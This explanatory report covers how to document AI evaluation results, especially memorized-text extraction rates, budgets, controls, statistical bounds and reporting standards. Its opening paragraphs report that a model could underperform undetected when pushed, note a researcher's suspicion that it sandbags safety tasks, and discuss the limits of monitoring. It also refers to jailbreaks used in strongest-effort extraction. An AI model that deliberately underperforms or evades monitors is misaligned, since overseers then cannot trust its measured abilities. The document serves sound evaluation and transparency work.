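OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should consider that absence alongside the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring. OpenAI also reports that the model could underperform in evaluations undetected when researchers pushed it to. According to the news site Transformer, the card says of covert sandbagging that "we would likely be unable to catch it". This finding is evidence that the model can underperform undetected when instructed to, not that it does so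 unprompted. But Marcus Williams, an OpenAI researcher who works on monitoring, suspects Astra of sandbagging on some safety tasks.

Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that monitoring found no instances of sandbagging. How reassuring this is depends on what share of cases the monitoring would catch. If it would catch 90%, finding none in a large sample is good evidence that sandbagging is rare. But if it would catch only 1%, it would have more than a one-in-three chance of missing all of a hundred cases.

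## What to report with an extraction rate

An extraction rate, like a report of no sandbagging, means little without a description of the procedure that produced it. The form below lists the details a reader needs.

### A reporting form

| Field | What to state | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | Whether the rate is about what the weights contain, what a determined person can extract, or what ordinary users receive | A low rate in ordinary chats shows that the model has memorized little |
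| Model and safeguards | The exact version, any fine-tuning, and the refusals and filters in force | A model that refused lacks the knowledge |
| Access | Public product, API, token probabilities or weights | Any customer could do what a tester with special access did |
| Prompts | The full text or the rule that generates it, and how much of the original it contains | The model remembered words that the prompt supplied |
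| Decoding | Greedy or sampling, with temperature and cut-offs | Nobody can extract a passage that greedy decoding missed |
| Budget and stopping rule | Attempts or tokens per item, and when the tester stops | A model leaks more, when in fact it had more attempts |
| Match rule or grader | Minimum length and permitted differences, or the grader's instructions and error rate | Stock phrases and grading errors are successes |
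| Denominator | What the rate is a share of, and how the tester chose the items | A rate per conversation contradicts a rate per article |
| Controls | The result of the same procedure on unseen text, or on a model without the knowledge | Predictable text and lucky guesses are memorization |
| Configurations tried | Every prompt, setting and model version, including the failures | The best run is a typical run |
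| Uncertainty | An interval, and the unit that the tester treats as independent | No successes means a rate of zero |

It is best to write down the claim before running the test, because most of the other entries depend on it. For example, a claim about what is in the weights needs controls but no query budget.

The report should also state what result would count against the claim. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological knowledge in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. They ask developers to state which scores would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and whether they chose those scores before running the test. In one of their invented examples, a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, is strong evidence that the model can't troubleshoot laboratory work like an expert.

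The stopping rule is easy to overlook. Suppose every passage in a test has a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt. The tester stops at the first match, divides one by the number of attempts, and averages the results over all the passages. A passage that appears on the hundredth attempt contributes 1%, but one that happens to appear on the second contributes 50%. The expected average is

−p × ln(p) / (1 − p) = 4.7% for p = 1%

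which is almost five times the true rate. Dividing all the matches by all the attempts avoids most of this error.

For tests of hazardous knowledge, the scoring field has to include the answer format. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from OpenAI's report on o3. On a virology troubleshooting test, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% when they had to pick one correct answer per question. SecureBio, which designed the test, later required them to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier format had apparently hidden an improvement. OpenAI had stated which format it used, so readers could work out why the two results differed.

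Naming a dataset is not enough to identify the denominator. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), which describes a toolkit for privacy tests, reports greedy extraction rates between 4.5% and 6.5% for Pythia 12B on the Enron emails, depending on the match rule. Hayes and colleagues found 3.07% for the same model and decoding rule. The gap could come from the choice of emails, how each group prepared them, or the match rules. Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues avoided this problem in the rerun for *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* by discussing the sample with Hayes's group and using the same 10,000 passages.

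The list of configurations matters because trying more of them makes a false positive more likely. If a tester tries 20 independent procedures on a passage that the model never saw, and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%. The false-positive guarantee that Cooper and colleagues derive from matched controls holds only if the tester fixes the whole procedure before seeing any scores.

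### The form filled in for one result

The 4.4% extraction rate for Pythia 2.8B is a good test of the form, because Hayes and colleagues documented it unusually well.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim tested | How many emails a person could extract by sampling repeatedly, given the start of each |
| Model and safeguards | Pythia 2.8B, with no chat training and no filter |
| Access | Token probabilities, from public weights |
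| Prompts | The first 50 tokens of each email, with no instructions |
| Decoding | Top-k sampling, k = 40, temperature 1 |
| Budget and stopping rule | 500,000 queries per email and a required certainty of 90%; calculated from the probabilities, so no stopping rule |
| Match rule | The next 50 tokens, word for word |
| Denominator | 10,000 Enron emails from the training data |
| Controls | 0.3% on 10,000 unseen emails from a spam-filtering dataset |
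| Configurations tried | Required certainties from 10% to 99.9%, greedy decoding, other sampling settings, other models and other training data |
| Uncertainty | 4.0% to 4.8% (95% interval), if the emails are independent |

The interval in the last row follows from the 4.4% and the sample size. It is probably too narrow, because emails quote one another and often end with the same disclaimer, so 10,000 emails contain less information than 10,000 unrelated texts.

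The completed form shows that for 4.4% of these emails, a person who has the first 50 tokens and samples 500,000 times has at least a 90% chance of seeing the next 50. This is far from a realistic attack, since testing all 10,000 emails that way would take five billion queries. The 4.4% also doesn't apply to Pythia's training data as a whole. Hayes and colleagues warn that rates on the Enron emails may not match those for a representative sample.

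The control is the weakest entry because the unseen emails only roughly match Enron's. This probably doesn't change the conclusion, since 4.4% is so far above 0.3%, but it would matter if the two rates were closer.

### A curve instead of a single budget

The budget of 500,000 queries is arbitrary, and Hayes and colleagues deliberately don't recommend one. They plot the extraction rate against the number of queries instead. These are points on the curve for Pythia 2.8B at a required certainty of 90%:

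| Queries per email | Emails extracted |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | Close to 0% |
| About 56 | 1.3% |
| 500,000 | 4.4% |
| No limit | 9.04% |

The figure of 56 comes from the 4% generation probability at which sampling matches the greedy rate. A company that allows ten queries per customer can read its risk from the first row, and someone worried about an attacker with their own computers can use the third. Neither could do this if the paper had reported only the 4.4%.

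A curve also shows whether more queries would still raise the rate. Between 56 and 500,000 queries, the rate rises by about 0.8 percentage points for every tenfold increase in queries. A tester who stopped at 1,000 queries should therefore describe the result as a lower bound. If the curve had been flat from 1,000 to 500,000 queries, the tester could say that more sampling with the same prompts was unlikely to add much, though a different method still might.

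The controls need a curve too, because false positives also increase with the budget. At a required certainty of 10%, the rate on the unseen emails stayed at effectively zero until about 50,000 queries and then began to rise. It remained below 1% even at very large budgets, compared with more than 5% for the training emails. Without the control curve, a reader couldn't tell how much of the late increase in the training emails' rate came from memorization.

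For a model with public weights, one pass over each passage gives the whole curve. A tester without access to probabilities has to generate outputs, but can use the leak@k formula to estimate the success rate for every budget up to 200 attempts from one set of 200 answers. If attempts differ greatly in length, as they do in hacking tests, the horizontal axis should show tokens or money instead of attempts. For fine-tuning, it could show the number of training examples.

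### Three rates instead of one

Even a good curve describes only one procedure, and no single procedure suits every purpose. Developers should therefore publish the extraction rate under ordinary use, the rate from a fixed protocol used for every model, and the rate from their strongest attempt at extraction.

The ordinary-use rate comes from a random sample of real conversations, with the product's usual settings and filters. It predicts how often customers will receive memorized text, but only while the product and its users stay much the same.

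The rate to use for comparing models or tracking progress is one measured with a fixed protocol, which gives every model the same items, prompts, budget and match rule. For open-weight models, a sensible starting point is the probability test with 50-token prefixes, along with longer prefixes and matched controls. The protocol will become outdated, as fixed token budgets have, so it needs a version number. Whoever runs it should test some older models with each new version so that readers can connect the new results to earlier ones. Developers might also train their models to resist the published prompts, so whoever runs the protocol should keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly.

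In a strongest-effort test, the tester uses whatever works best on each model, including jailbreaks, fine-tuning and better scaffolds. The resulting rate is a lower bound on what an equally skilled attacker could achieve and, as with the book extractions, isn't suitable for ranking models.

These are examples of wording that each kind of result supports:

| Kind of result | Supported | Not supported |
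|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use | About one in 830,000 sampled ChatGPT conversations contained a verbatim match with the publishers' articles. | Users can't extract the articles from ChatGPT. |
| Fixed protocol | On the same 10,000 emails, greedy decoding extracted 1.3% from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. | Pythia 2.8B has memorized 1.3% of its training data. |
| Strongest effort, with a success | One run extracted 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, nearly word for word. | Claude 3.7 Sonnet copies more than GPT-4.1. |
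| Strongest effort, without a success | None of the listed methods produced the passage within 10,000 attempts each. | The model has not memorized the passage. |

The same distinctions apply to dangerous abilities. Kimi K3 completed the simulated attack in one of ten attempts. This shows that it can complete the simulation, but doesn't show that it would succeed 10% of the time against real companies.

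### Uncertainty when nothing comes out

A test with no successes still leaves room for a rate above zero. If each of n independent trials succeeds with probability p, the chance of no success at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is a rounded value of −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. For 100 trials without a success, the upper bound is therefore about 3%.

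Deciding what counts as a trial is difficult. OpenAI's expert generated over 68,000 outputs from about 710 articles and found no regurgitation. The upper bound on the regurgitation rate is 3/68,000, or 0.0044%, if each output is a trial, but 3/710, or 0.42%, if each article is a trial, which is almost a hundred times higher.

The two bounds apply to different questions. If the expert generated more outputs from the same 710 articles with the same prompts, we could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.0044% of them, on average, would contain a match. This holds even if some articles are easier to extract than others, provided each has the same number of outputs. But the publishers also care about the articles that the expert didn't test, and generating about 96 outputs per article adds little information about those. Suppose the model reproduces one article in 300 every time someone asks and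 never reproduces the rest. A random sample of 710 would miss all of the memorized articles 9% of the time, and in that case the expert would see no matches however many outputs they generated. Across all the articles, 0.33% of outputs would still contain a match, which is about 75 times the 0.0044% bound.

The 0.42% bound is therefore the right one for a claim about the publishers' articles in general. If the 710 were a random sample of all 10.8 million works in the case, that bound would allow for up to about 45,000 works that yield a match within 96 outputs. For a claim about one particular article, the tester has only about 96 trials, so the bound on that article's rate per output is about 3%.

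Repeated outputs are often partly independent, and survey statisticians have a standard approximation for this. With m outputs per work and a correlation of ρ between outputs from the same work, the effective number of trials is

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

The effective sample size ranges from 68,000 outputs if ρ is 0 to 710 works if ρ is 1. At 0.1, it is about 6,500, and the upper bound is roughly 0.05%. A test with no successes contains no information about ρ, so counting works is safer. Works can also be related, as when several newspapers publish the same agency story, and a tester should then count the group as one unit.

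If some attempts succeed, the tester can calculate an exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval, as Cooper and colleagues do for their Wikipedia passages. This again requires independent items. For overlapping passages from a set of books, it is better to resample whole books and recalculate the rate each time. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommend explicit statistical models that estimate how hard each test item is and separate the sources of variation.

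None of these intervals includes the error from a weak method or a biased sample, such as a set of logs with many conversations missing.

### What existing standards require

STREAM comes closest to the form above. It has 28 criteria, which McCaslin and colleagues refined with comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and non-profits. Three of the criteria concern elicitation:

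- The developer must identify the versions it tested and state whether any was identical to the released model. If it tested only other versions, full credit requires an estimate of how their abilities differ from the released model's.
- It must list the safeguards in force and any attempts to bypass them. For full credit it must also describe how thorough those attempts were, and where refusals affected the results, it should disclose by how much.
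- It must describe the prompts, sampling strategy, tools, scaffold and any fine-tuning. Full credit also requires the temperature, the limits on time or tokens, and details of the fine-tuning data.

Developers must also report a measure of uncertainty and, for full credit, the number of runs. They must report results under other important test conditions or state that they tried none. But they don't have to list every configuration they tried, so they could still leave out failed prompts. The first version of STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks, though McCaslin and colleagues expect that extending it to other subjects would be fairly simple.

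*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much shorter format, based on a review of 68 papers, that is easier to read than a long safety report. Each score appears next to its benchmark, metric and prompting method, and the card has space for outside risk assessments. But the sample cards have no columns for temperature, number of attempts or uncertainty, so an extraction rate would lose most of its context unless the developer put these details in the footnotes. The card for Qwen3 4B also shows large gaps in the original reporting, since the metric is unavailable for most of the benchmarks and there are no safety results.

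Despite the similar name, *Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) describes a different system, which automatically collects published results and shows readers which details are missing. The minimum for repeating an ordinary benchmark test is the temperature and the maximum output length. For agents, it also includes the software used to run the test, the plan and the limits. The system gives a warning when a field is missing, but it doesn't give grades.

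Official guidance mostly concerns ordinary benchmark tests. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments by March 2026 on AI 800-2, a voluntary draft guide. In July an international network of evaluators published guidance for outside testers (NAAIMES, 2026), which the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources summarizes in *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026). The network's guidance excludes adversarial tests of safeguards, tests of agents and the interpretation of results, so it omits much of what determines a strongest-effort rate. For tests of agents, it refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents.

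The same month, NIST released draft templates for public documentation of AI systems, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). NIST plans to submit the final version to a standards organization, so the templates could be a good place for fields such as budget and controls.

The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* covers how to run the tests and is meant to keep testers from underestimating what a model can do. It complements a reporting form, because a test can be fully documented and still be weak.

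The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires companies that sign it to give a safety report to a regulator, the EU's AI Office, before putting a model on the market, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signing is voluntary, and companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission's powers to request information and access to models were due to begin on August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Much of the detail may therefore be available to officials but not to the public.

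### How well developers comply

The most direct evidence comes from Reed and colleagues, who compared three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the reports gave full details of elicitation for any test, included an example question, or stated concretely what results would have changed its conclusions.

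The reports differed on the other criteria. For each company's best-documented test, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic 11 of 23 and Google 5 of 19. For the virology test, only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

These results predate STREAM, so they show what companies reported by default, not whether they ignored a standard. Reed and colleagues chose some of the most detailed reports available, so typical reports were probably worse. Their overall impression was that reporting was improving.

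Ghosh and colleagues examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one detail needed to repeat the test. The temperature was missing from 93.9%, and none of the results for agents included the limits on the test. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with results from both the developer and an outside tester, the developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outside testers' entries contained 16.6% of them.

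Some of these gaps may be due to how the results were collected. The system gathers them from leaderboards, converted files and volunteers, so it could miss a setting that a developer published in an appendix. The figures are better evidence of what a reader can easily find than of everything companies have disclosed. Even so, a limit missing from every agent result is a serious gap, given how much the budget affects scores.

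More recent reviews suggest that the problem continues. *Model cards...collect ‘em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, September 2026) found that AI companies reporting the same benchmark may use different versions, tools or settings. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* praises Anthropic for strong elicitation in some of its tests, but finds that the leading companies' safety frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits. An online critique, *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, argues that companies elicit their models too weakly and publish too little for outsiders to tell how much this matters.

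### Secrecy, cost and gaming

Publishing a working jailbreak or a method for restoring dangerous knowledge could help attackers, which is a good reason to withhold certain prompts and training data. That reason hardly applies to the rest of the form, because an attacker gains little from learning the denominator, the number of attempts or the width of the confidence interval. If a flaw can be fixed, delaying publication may be enough. Nasr and colleagues, for example, gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing their attack on ChatGPT.

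If some details must stay secret, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and publish a statement from it. Reed and colleagues recommend the same for commercially valuable elicitation methods. The public form should state which entries are confidential, who checked them, and what they concluded. For example, an auditor might confirm that the developer tried 40 jailbreaks and published the highest resulting rate.

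Restricted disclosure works only if the auditor is free to report problems. OpenAI had to approve METR's published review of its gpt-oss tests, so readers can't be sure that it contains every criticism. The EU's code requires independent outside evaluators, but according to the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a company is exempt if its model is similarly safe to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes more rigorous outside assessment of the leading companies. Until such audits are common, a secret method that someone is said to have checked deserves less weight than a method that anyone can repeat.

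Critics are right that results from strongest-effort tests aren't comparable, which is the reason to publish a fixed-protocol rate as well. These tests can also be expensive, though the cost depends heavily on the kind of test. In Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues' rerun, scoring all 10,000 Enron passages with Pythia 2.8B took about three and a half minutes on four graphics processors, and the same calculation gives the whole budget curve. Fine-tuning a large model or running hundreds of long hacking attempts costs far more. It makes sense to reserve that effort for models whose release would be hard to reverse and for abilities close to a danger threshold. A developer that can't afford it can still publish the budget it actually used and avoid claiming that extraction is impossible.

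The last objection is that companies will learn to fill in the form without revealing anything. For example, a company could write "custom fine-tuning", which is true but tells a reader almost nothing. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones, such as whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key. They also had five people score two reports with a draft of the standard, and used their comments to clarify it.

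Companies can give specific answers and still game the report in more serious ways. A company could choose a flattering denominator, leave out unsuccessful configurations, or use weak methods and call them its strongest effort. Registering the claim and procedure with an outside body before the test makes the first two harder. Independent reruns also help, but they are rare. In Ghosh and colleagues' data, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Many of those differences may have innocent causes, such as different settings, but nobody can tell unless the organizations report their settings.

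McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed, so a complete report is no evidence that a model is safe. It does make a weak test easier to recognise. A reader who sees "ten attempts, one prompt, no fine-tuning" next to a claim that nobody can extract the material has good reason to reject the claim.
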